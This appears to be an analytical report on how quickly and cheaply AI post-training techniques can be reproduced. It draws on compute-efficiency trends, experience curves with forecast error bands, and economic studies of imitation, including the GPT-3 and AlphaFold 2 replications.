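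How fast prices fall also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest range of scores that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest. Applying the average rate to an old, easy target would overestimate how fast its price will fall.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the fall in training compute. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to a model's training compute, F:

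C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of Llama models trained with a common recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This result is very sensitive to k, and the yearly factor is four if k is estimated only from Llama 2 models and 20 if it is estimated only from Llama 3.1 models. The higher central estimate, a factor of nine, comes from following the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they had the highest scores.

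### Why these rates don't measure replication

None of these rates tracks the cost of reproducing a post-training technique. Prices for running models reflect the cost of using a finished model, and a developer can lower them by spending more on training, for example by distilling a large model into a small one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute for running a model tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much compute in training.

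The estimates from Ho and colleagues cover the whole training run, most of which is usually pre-training. A new post-training method that raises scores also raises b. The estimate then shows a fall in the compute needed for a given score, even if post-training has become more expensive. Ho and colleagues also removed distilled models from their data, because a distilled model benefits from its teacher's compute but its own total doesn't include it. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excludes many of the cheapest copies.

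Small teams may also see smaller gains than these averages. Tadepalli describes experiments in which researchers retrained older model designs with and without particular improvements. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. The remaining factor of about 2.6 amounts to only 9% a year over the 11 years. These experiments concern pre-training, but post-training improvements could depend on scale in the same way.

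The hardware trend could slow too. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) assumes that the cost of computation improves by 25% a year in normal conditions and by 10% a year if the current memory shortage lasts. Contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

Reinforcement learning software provides more direct evidence. Ettinger and colleagues report that their improvements made training four times as fast, but one team's gain on one system doesn't establish a yearly rate. PostTrainBench tracks how the score rises at a fixed price, not how the price of a fixed score falls. A direct measure would hold f constant and add up the same seven lines every few months.

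### What each new public model gives away

A copier's costs can drop suddenly when another company releases a better base model, because the copier benefits from that model's pre-training, and sometimes its post-training, without paying for it. Thomson started from a model that was already capable of reasoning and averaged 73.0 across the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used. Their training raised the average to 78.5, although the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. If Thomson Reuters had started from an untrained network, it would also have had to pay for the training that produced the starting model.

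A better base model can also reduce the compute needed for the training that follows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes experiments in which a larger model used a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute to match a model with 8 billion parameters.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, found a way to take over instruction following with no further training. They first trained Alibaba's Qwen3 base models on Cantonese and Hong Kong text. They then subtracted the weights of Alibaba's base model from those of its post-trained version and added the difference to their own:

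new weights = Cantonese base + (Qwen3 post-trained − Qwen3 base)

On a test of Cantonese and Hong Kong knowledge, the merged 8-billion-parameter model beat Alibaba's post-trained version by about 3%, and the 30-billion-parameter model fell about 3% short. Merging took almost no compute, but it also copied how Alibaba's models reason, and the smaller merged model reasoned in Simplified Chinese. Cheng and colleagues used RLVR to make the models reason in Cantonese, which took 441 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 1,256 for the larger, over 80% of all the GPU time they used for post-training.

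Public datasets also spread costs. Each additional model trained on the corpus from *It's All Training* lowers the corpus's cost per model. A copier that counts only its own spending may see the price of reproduction fall while everyone's combined spending rises.

These gains make a fixed level of performance cheaper to reach, but they don't always make a technique cheaper to reproduce. Ai2 included instructions and examples of reasoning in the later part of Olmo 3's base training. A base model trained this way starts from a higher score and needs less post-training, but some of the cost has moved from post-training to base training. The value of f might not change, because it measures the gain over the base score. The free gains would also stop if companies such as Alibaba no longer released their best weights.

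### The rising cost of reinforcement learning

Meanwhile, the leading laboratories are using more compute for reinforcement learning, which makes their newest models more expensive to reproduce. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI increased this compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, an early version of R1 that learned by reinforcement learning alone. That was only 3.75% of its pre-training compute, so there was plenty of room to use more.

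Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours finding out what such spending buys. At the $2 an hour used for Olmo 3, which is probably too low for their newer GB200 chips, the study cost at least $800,000. Its longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with only 8 billion parameters. They found that the share of maths problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve as compute, C, increases:

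R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling the method approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging it gives the compute needed for a fraction p of the possible gain:

C = C_mid × (p/(1 − p))^(1/B)

If B = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching half of it, and reaching 95% takes 19 times as much. A copier who accepts half the gain can therefore spend far less than one who needs a close match. Most teams never get near the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in the range they can afford, each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points. If a doubling adds three points, a gain of 12 points takes 16 times the compute.

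Some failures can't be fixed by spending more. Khatri and colleagues found that small rounding differences between the software that writes answers and the software that updates the model held the ceiling at 0.52. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it to 0.61. A copier who didn't know this could run the older setup for years without reaching 0.55. They also found that some methods that looked best in short runs were worse in long ones, so a team that can afford only short runs may choose the wrong recipe. To reduce that risk, a developer can fit one of their curves to the early part of a run and estimate where it will end. Khatri and colleagues published both the curves and the fix, so other teams can use them for free.

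The best division of compute may also shift towards reinforcement learning as models grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the ideal share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% of all training compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny compared with frontier systems, so the trend might not continue. The split also varies widely among smaller projects. The Indic model used 763 GPU-hours for its released reinforcement learning run and about 17,000 for SFT, while Cheng and colleagues spent most of their post-training time on RLVR.

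An operation costs more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the chips spend much of their time waiting while the model writes its answers one token at a time. During post-training of EngGPT2, an Italian model, the chips ran at less than 10% of their theoretical speed. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training used about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours, which is 1.6% of the time but only 0.6% of the arithmetic operations. A cost estimate based on FLOP alone would therefore put post-training's share of the cost at less than half its true value.

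Environments (tasks and the software for running them) and graders add to the cost. Cheng and colleagues had to build their own checks for whether a model follows instructions in Cantonese, because some of the rules in existing tasks depend on how a language is written and can't just be translated. For legal work, Thomson Reuters paid experts and used other open-weight models as judges. Its $40 million figure includes these costs, but the $450,000 figure for the final run excludes at least the experts' pay.

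Longer tasks make each attempt more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. In one case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the cost of reinforcement learning may rise similarly, since training also requires the model to attempt tasks, usually many times.

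If better algorithms and hardware together make a fixed training result 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 times cheaper each year, they would need about 20 months to offset a tenfold increase like the one from o1 to o3. This estimate is rough because researchers measured those rates for other purposes. Someone trying to match o1 in 2026 has had most of that time to benefit from the falling cost, but matching the newest model means paying for the larger run.

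In Matsuoka's scenario, the cost of a frontier training run rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of matching the previous frontier from an open base falls from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million. The starting ratio of about 40 between the two implies a replication cost of about $38 million today, so that cost falls by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. Matsuoka chose these inputs rather than measuring them, and a single better open model could cut the replication cost by a larger factor in a day.

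## What can experience curves predict?

Engineers and economists have long used two rules to forecast costs from past declines. One predicts a product's cost from how much of it an industry has made, and the other predicts it from the date. Both work fairly well for products such as memory chips and solar panels. For post-training, they can estimate when the cost will fall to a given level, but with a very wide margin of error, and they don't predict the sudden drops that follow the release of a good public model.

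### Two rules for falling costs

In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is

c = a·x^(−b)

where c is the cost of one unit, x is the cumulative number of units made, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The saving per doubling is the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b). If b = 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, so if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51.

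Under the other rule, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however much the industry makes:

c = c₀·e^(−gt)

Here c₀ is today's cost, t is the number of years from now and g is the rate of decline. A fourfold fall each year means g = ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers call this formula a generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

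The rules have different practical implications. If Wright's law describes the cause, an industry can lower its costs by producing more, whereas under the time trend it only has to wait. But past data rarely show which rule is right. If cumulative production grows exponentially, x = x₀·e^(rt), and Wright's law becomes

c = a·x₀^(−b)·e^(−brt)

which is the time trend with g = br. A steady fall in cost and a steady rise in production therefore always produce a Wright's law curve, with b = g/r, whatever caused the fall. For example, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, report that the cost of solar panels fell with g = 0.121 while cumulative production grew with r = 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, and so is the value of b they estimated directly.

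The rules make different predictions only when production is uneven. If an industry stopped producing for two years and its costs kept falling, that would count against Wright's law. Such cases are rare. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found roughly exponential growth in cumulative production for almost all of the 62 technologies it covered.

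### How well the rules have forecast

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, and the time trend was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so forecast accuracy depends more on how erratic the technology is than on the choice of formula.

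Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock with a permanent effect. Using six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead.

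The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the model predicted. But the squared errors were about twice as large as its simplest version predicted, because unusually good years tend to follow one another, as do bad ones. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model described the errors well. They could then estimate, for instance, that solar panels had about a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

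Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Wright's law with 51 technologies. Wright's law only slightly outperformed the time trend, even with the advantage of being given the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

It isn't clear whether such forecasts usually overestimate or underestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than expert judgement or either rule predicted.

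### What counts as experience in post-training

In an experience curve for aircraft, x is the number of aircraft built. A forecaster of post-training costs could instead count training runs, tokens or published papers, and the learning rate depends on that choice.

Suppose the number of post-training runs ever made doubles every six months, and the cost of a given reproduction falls fourfold each year. Runs then double twice a year while cost halves twice, so cost halves with every doubling of runs, giving b = 1 and a learning rate of 50%. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey of other industries in which the vast majority of learning rates were between 5% and 40%. The table compares this example with products that Lafond and colleagues studied. The growth rates in the last three rows are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on what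 one counts.

| Product | Yearly growth in cumulative total | Yearly fall in cost | b | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 1.4 times | 1.04 times | 0.07 | 5% |
| Solar panels | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 0.38 | 23% |
| DRAM memory chips | 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 0.68 | 38% |
| Hard disks | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 0.91 | 47% |
| Post-training, counting tokens | 10 times (assumed) | 4 times (assumed) | 0.60 | 34% |
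| Post-training, counting runs | 4 times (assumed) | 4 times (assumed) | 1.00 | 50% |
| Post-training, counting papers | 2 times (assumed) | 4 times (assumed) | 2.00 | 75% |

An industry can have a high learning rate without learning quickly from experience. Isopropyl alcohol has a learning rate of 69% in the same data, but its cost fell by only about 4% a year because cumulative production grew even more slowly. A 50% learning rate for post-training might similarly mean that much of the saving comes from something other than the runs, such as better base models that someone else paid for.

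Runs are a poor measure of experience because researchers learn much more from some than from others. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR (2026) counts 77 records in its main track, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 between May 2024 and March 2026. If each record counts as one unit of experience, these endpoints give a learning rate of about 42%. But the records leave out failed attempts. In another track, AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026).

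Tokens seem a more natural measure of experience, since a model's error falls as a power law when its training data grows. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes this as Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft". But that curve describes how one model improves as its developer trains it on more data, while someone reproducing a technique needs to know how the price of a fixed result changes over the years. The s1 paper also found that more tokens don't always help.

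Novikov also explains why a good fit is weak evidence of the cause. In the simplest version of his model, a learner meets situations at random and masters each one at the first encounter. If there are 100 equally common situations, the learner can handle 63% of them after 100 encounters and 87% after 200, and the remaining errors shrink exponentially. If a few situations are common and many are rare, the errors follow a power law instead. Novikov finds three mechanisms that produce curves of the same shape. A copier's costs could therefore follow Wright's law closely even if practice isn't the reason they fall.

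Counting papers captures the knowledge that copiers share but leaves out what the leading laboratories keep private. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader measure, research effort, which combines staff, computing for experiments and the use of AI systems to help with research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research as the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, a ratio of the same form as b = g/r. Some of the data they need isn't public; for example, they found none on how much computing laboratories use to run AI for their own research.

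Estimates of such returns are very uncertain even with better data. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives a 90% interval of 0.46 to 3.67 for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning (how little practice a system needs to reach a given skill). Read as values of b, these imply that doubling research effort cuts the practice needed by 27% to 92%. The paper also finds that simply dividing the two growth rates probably overstates the return substantially in computer chess, the field with the best data.

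### A worked forecast and its error band

Forecasting from the time trend is more practical than using an experience curve because there is no agreed measure of experience. If a reproduction costs $1 million today, it would cost $10,000 after ln(100)/g years, where g is the natural log of the factor by which the cost falls each year. If better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost by a factor of 3.9 each year, g is 1.36 and the fall takes 3.4 years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a range for how quickly the cost of running models falls, with a top rate of tenfold a year. At that rate, the fall would take two years.

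The random walk adds an error band. The variance of the forecast error in the natural logarithm of cost is roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m)

- τ is the number of years ahead.
- K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, so K = 0.5 means that in a typical year, the cost ends up about 1.6 times above or below the trend.
- m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the trend.

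The τ term reflects new shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m term reflects error in the estimated trend, and it grows faster because a wrong trend produces larger errors the further ahead it is extended.

Nobody has measured K for post-training, so any value is an assumption. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, with K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76g. For a technology that becomes 3.9 times cheaper each year, this gives K of about 1. That extends their rule beyond its data, because the fastest technology they studied, DNA sequencing, became 2.3 times cheaper each year (K = 0.83). The table uses K = 1 and, for steadier progress, K = 0.5. It assumes m = 5.

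| Assumed yearly fall | Years until the central forecast is $10,000 | Assumed K | Range with a two-in-three chance | Range with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 times | 3.4 | 0.5 | $3,000 to $33,000 | $1,000 to $100,000 |
| 3.9 times | 3.4 | 1 | $900 to $110,000 | $90 to $1.1 million |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 0.5 | $4,300 to $23,000 | $1,900 to $52,000 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1 | $1,900 to $53,000 | $380 to $270,000 |

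In the second row, the 95% range includes no fall in cost over 3.4 years. About 40% of the variance in that row comes from estimating the trend from only five yearly changes. The standard deviation is 2.4 on the log scale, or about 1.7 years of progress at the assumed rate.

These ranges are probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found squared errors twice as large as the simple formula implies, which would widen the two-in-three range in the second row to about $350 to $290,000. At ten times a year, their rule gives a K of about 1.8, well above the values in the table.

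A forecast made without this formula was even less certain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, including gains from post-training. It predicts that this compute will fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. That interval corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.8 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 1.1 for the formula's one-year forecast with K = 1 and m = 5.

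### A test on GPT-2

Post-training has no long series of prices for one fixed result. The nearest equivalent comes from pre-training, where the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has repeatedly reproduced GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Karpathy estimates that the original training cost about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He reproduced the model for $672 in 2024, and by January 2026 he estimated that he could get a better score for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

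A forecaster in 2024 who knew only the first and middle prices would have calculated that the price was falling by a factor of 2.3 a year. Extending that rate for two years gives $127, which is 1.7 times the actual $73. The error would be larger if the forecast began later in 2024. With K = 0.5 and m = 5, the two-in-three range for two years ahead is $55 to $290, which includes the actual price. This is only weak support for the method, because a range that wide could include the actual price even if the forecast were poor. Two prices also aren't enough to estimate K, so the forecaster would have had to use a value from other technologies.

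*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* breaks down the fall in cost between 2019 and 2024. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of about ten, better data and more efficient use of it for about three, and fuller use of the chips for a little over two. Each of these gains has its own limit (chip use can't exceed 100%, for example), so the cost may not keep falling at the same rate.

The estimated rate also depends heavily on the start date. The NanoGPT speedrun's 31-fold gain took 22 months, or a factor of 6.6 per year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* measures the same contest from GPT-2's release, which spreads a gain of about the same size over seven years and lowers the rate to a factor of 1.6 per year. A hundredfold gain takes about two and a half years at the faster rate and almost ten at the slower one.

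### Short records, moving targets and missing failures

A new post-training technique might have two or three published reproductions before the field moves on, so the data on each technique are likely to stay sparse. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* notes that even the longest-running machine-learning benchmarks have had only around a dozen improvements. Epoch instead studied video-game speedrunning records, which were numerous enough to show that the size of each improvement followed a power law in the number of earlier records.

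The product being measured also changes over time. Farmer and Lafond had this problem with television sets, which improved so much that their prices aren't comparable across decades. Even the GPT-2 series switched from one test of common-sense sentence completion in 2024 to a combined score on 22 tests in 2026. For copies of a post-training technique, this problem probably makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

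Failed attempts to reproduce a technique have no price, so they are missing from the record. Farmer and Lafond's data also leaves out failures. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear power, whose costs rose. That suited a study of improving technologies, but someone forecasting the cost of a new technique doesn't know whether it will fall. If one technique in five never became cheaper, the chance of reaching $10,000 by the central date would drop from 50% to 40%.

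Some costs may also have a floor. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) examines more than a century of American power plants. Plants became cheaper to build until 1970, and their efficiency rose from below 3% to more than 30%. But the price of coal showed no long-term trend, and it sets a floor under the cost of electricity from these plants.

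For a team copying a technique, the equivalent might be the pay of engineers and of the experts who write and grade tasks. Suppose $100,000 of the $1 million reproduction is pay that doesn't fall, while the other $900,000 falls by a factor of 3.9 each year. After 3.4 years the total is $109,000, compared with $10,000 if the whole cost had fallen at that rate.

The price of running models shows a similar pattern. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) fitted the cost of getting a correct answer to a curve that levels off at a floor. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the part of the cost above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. On knowledge tests, the cost dropped sharply with the first models and then levelled off, so a forecast based on the first drop would have overestimated later savings.

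### When a public teacher arrives

The time trend and Wright's law both assume that cost falls through many small improvements, but the largest savings in reproducing these techniques have come suddenly, with the release of a new base model or teacher model.

Reasoning models are an extreme case. A forecaster in January 2025 who started from the $294,000 DeepSeek spent on R1's post-training, and assumed that costs fall by a factor of 3.9 a year, would have predicted that reasoning training would take almost five years to reach $450. Assuming a factor of ten, the forecaster would have predicted nearly three years. But the Sky-T1 team had already trained its model for under $450. Sky-T1 was much weaker than R1, so their costs aren't directly comparable. Still, Sky-T1's cost was low because it learned from another model's answers, a saving that no trend in the cost of reinforcement learning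 could have predicted.

The random walk can't easily represent such a jump either. Suppose a new teacher cuts the cost of a reproduction fiftyfold in a week. With K = 1, the cost typically moves at random by about 15% in a week, so the jump is practically impossible under the model. Raising K to allow for it would make the forecast far too uncertain in ordinary weeks.

Even in hardware, performance per dollar improves in steps. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

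A smooth curve can have the right average and still be badly wrong on a given date. Suppose hardware improvements cut the cost of a reproduction by a factor of 1.49 each year, and a useful public model released every two years cuts it by a further factor of 6.9. Together, these cut the cost by an average factor of 3.9 a year. A forecaster who applies that average just after one release will predict a cost about seven times too low for the day before the next, so a team that budgeted $10,000 would need $69,000.

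Experience curves fit best between public releases of useful models, when the target, the base model and the available teachers stay the same and costs fall because of better software and cheaper chips. Over longer periods, the forecaster has to estimate separately how fast the copier's own costs will fall and when the next useful model will become public. Past prices help estimate the fall in costs, but the timing of the next model depends on what companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta decide to release.

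## What do studies of imitation say about the lag?

Experience curves can forecast the cost of a copy, but not when someone will first make one. Economists have studied that timing in older industries since 1981, and two AI systems, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, have well-documented copies. On average, copying took less money and time than inventing. For GPT-3, though, most of the lag passed before the successful copier started work.

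### Imitation in older industries

The economists Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner were the first to try to measure how much imitation costs and how long it takes. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Imitation cost, as Mansfield describes it in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, covers everything from applied research to factory equipment and the start of marketing. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product goes on sale.

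On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long, but the figures varied widely by product. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original innovation. For about half, it took either less than 40% as long or longer than the original.

Rivals had imitated only 34 of the 48 products, so the innovating firms estimated what imitation would take for the other 14. The averages therefore describe how long copying takes once someone tries, excluding any delay beforehand.

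For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original. Often the innovator had spent years making related products and had gained know-how that patents don't disclose and rivals can't easily acquire. Patents gave less protection than people commonly assume. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying easier, because the firm would have had to reveal secret information. Leading AI laboratories also protect their post-training methods mainly by not publishing them.

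In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that within about a year, rivals generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked. Within 12 to 18 months, they learned of a firm's decision to develop one.

### The skill needed to copy

A rival that learns a secret still has to understand it well enough to use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that a firm builds this ability largely through the same research that produces its own findings.

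Cohen and Levinthal tested whether firms do research partly in order to learn, using data on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms. If they do, they should spend more on research where outside knowledge is useful but hard to apply. Managers of research laboratories had rated in a survey how relevant 11 sciences were to progress in their industries, and Cohen and Levinthal compared these ratings with research spending between 1975 and 1977. Spending rose more with the relevance of basic sciences such as physics, whose findings take more work to apply, than with the relevance of most applied sciences.

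Computer science was the exception among the applied fields, and its effect was similar to that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that it was advancing so fast that firms had to do more research just to keep up. Their study supports the mechanism but doesn't estimate the lag, because it measures spending rather than the speed of copying. Mansfield reports that countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making its new products sooner, even when the products were invented elsewhere.

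A rumour about reasoning models fits this pattern. Anson Ho of Epoch AI heard that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning training about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and he finds this plausible. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, a laboratory with strong researchers, its own training software and a frontier base model was able to reproduce the method knowing little more than that it worked.

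### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but that a deliberate replication took 23 months, until Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer trained it from scratch with an identical architecture and its scores came within 2% of the original's.

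The research collective EleutherAI also tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed, so the 23-month lag comes from the one success in two known attempts.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) | 0.14 |
| Compute cost including experiments | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) | 0.12 |
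| Core team | 25 people | 11 people | 0.44 |
| Length of the project | 92 days | 78 days | 0.85 |

Meta's copy cost far less than Mansfield's average but took no less time. Part of the saving came from starting later, because Meta's Nvidia A100 chips could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had used. Better public software also lowered the cost.

Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, adds that about four months passed between the end of Meta's training run and its paper. Those months and the project's 78 days account for six and a half of the 23 months. The other 16 or so passed before Meta began the project. Mansfield's definition of imitation time would exclude them, but anyone forecasting when a technique will spread has to count them.

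Cottier names access to compute as the largest obstacle to building such models and expertise as the next largest, though one can partly replace the other. He estimates that replicating GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, he estimates, a team could have afforded failed runs, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

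GPT-3 is a base model, and post-training usually needs much less compute, so its 23-month lag is probably longer than the lag for post-training techniques. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, is a better guide to how quickly a method can be copied from partial information. Ho's article for Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. The team knew the broad design, including what data went in and that the network used attention (a way of weighing which parts of the input matter to each other). It did not know the detailed architecture, the training objectives or several training tricks, which DeepMind published on the same day that the team published its own system, RoseTTAFold.

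RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on the proteins of CASP14, a structure prediction contest, while AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. More compute might have closed part of the ten-point gap, but Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was also more efficient. So a general description of AlphaFold 2 was enough to produce a good copy in seven months, though the unpublished details probably account for some of the gap.

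### How knowledge reaches a copier

Knowledge spreads between firms faster through published papers than through patented technology. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures this with citations and finds that the most common lag between American firms is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than the one-year lag in Mansfield's survey partly because a citation appears only after the citing firm has finished its own work.

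Unpublished techniques spread through people. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that in Silicon Valley it is accepted that staff chat with friends about the latest technical secrets of their models. Chinese developers share more of their work openly and build on one another's models. Staff also change employers, but Ho points out that they move in both directions between poorer and richer laboratories, so these moves favour followers less than one might expect.

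Sometimes the most useful information is that something can be done. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, others know the effort is worth making. Cottier estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He can't separate the effects of inside knowledge, the paper and the publicity. Excitement about GPT-3 surged only some time after the paper came out, when people began posting demonstrations made with OpenAI's service.

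Unwritten know-how slows copying, but in AI much of it ends up as software. OpenAI did not release the code it had used to train GPT-3 across many chips. Nvidia researchers worked out their own efficient methods and published them in a package called Megatron-LM, which Meta, EleutherAI and others then used. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 said that with this code and enough money a high school student could do the same. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, because each released tool or dataset makes the next copy easier. However, Sid Black of EleutherAI found Megatron-LM fast but frustrating and time-consuming to adapt.

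### Why the Bass model doesn't date the first copy

Once a first copy exists, others usually follow, and marketing researchers have a standard model for that stage. Frank Bass proposed it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on the sales of 11 products. In its compact form,

h(t) = p + q·F(t)

Here h(t) is the rate at which people who have not yet bought the product buy it at time t, and F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought it. p is the rate at which people buy regardless of what others do, and q is the strength of imitation.

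*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives the example of a temperature control unit with 16 million potential buyers, p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. No one has bought the unit at the start, so 10% of them buy it in the first period, or 1.6 million. In the second, the rate rises to 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.141, so 14.1% of the remaining 14.4 million buy it, or 2.0 million. Sales peak at about 2.5 million in the fourth period, then fall because fewer potential buyers remain.

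Before anyone has copied a technique, F is 0, so the imitation term is zero and only p is left. If M groups are trying independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is roughly M × p, and the expected wait is 1/(M × p) months. Ten groups with a 2% chance each would take about five months on average. The coefficient q shapes the Bass curve but does not affect this wait, and a forecaster can estimate it only from later copies. Lilien and colleagues ask for at least four observations to fit the model.

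The model also assumes that every potential adopter eventually adopts. Lilien and colleagues warn that its past data come mostly from successful products, which makes forecasts for new ones too favourable. The model suits questions about how a technique spreads after the first copy, such as how fast R1's training method spread to other groups during 2025. That spread can take much longer than the first copy. Mansfield found that in coal, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms to start using an important new technique.

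### Counting the techniques nobody has copied

The constant rate that remains when F is 0, which statisticians call a hazard, also offers a simple way to account for techniques that are still uncopied. In an invented example, outsiders have copied four techniques, after 1, 4, 4 and 7 months, while two others are still uncopied after 6 and 10 months. The four copied techniques took an average of 4 months, but that average ignores the 16 months during which outsiders could have copied the other two and didn't.

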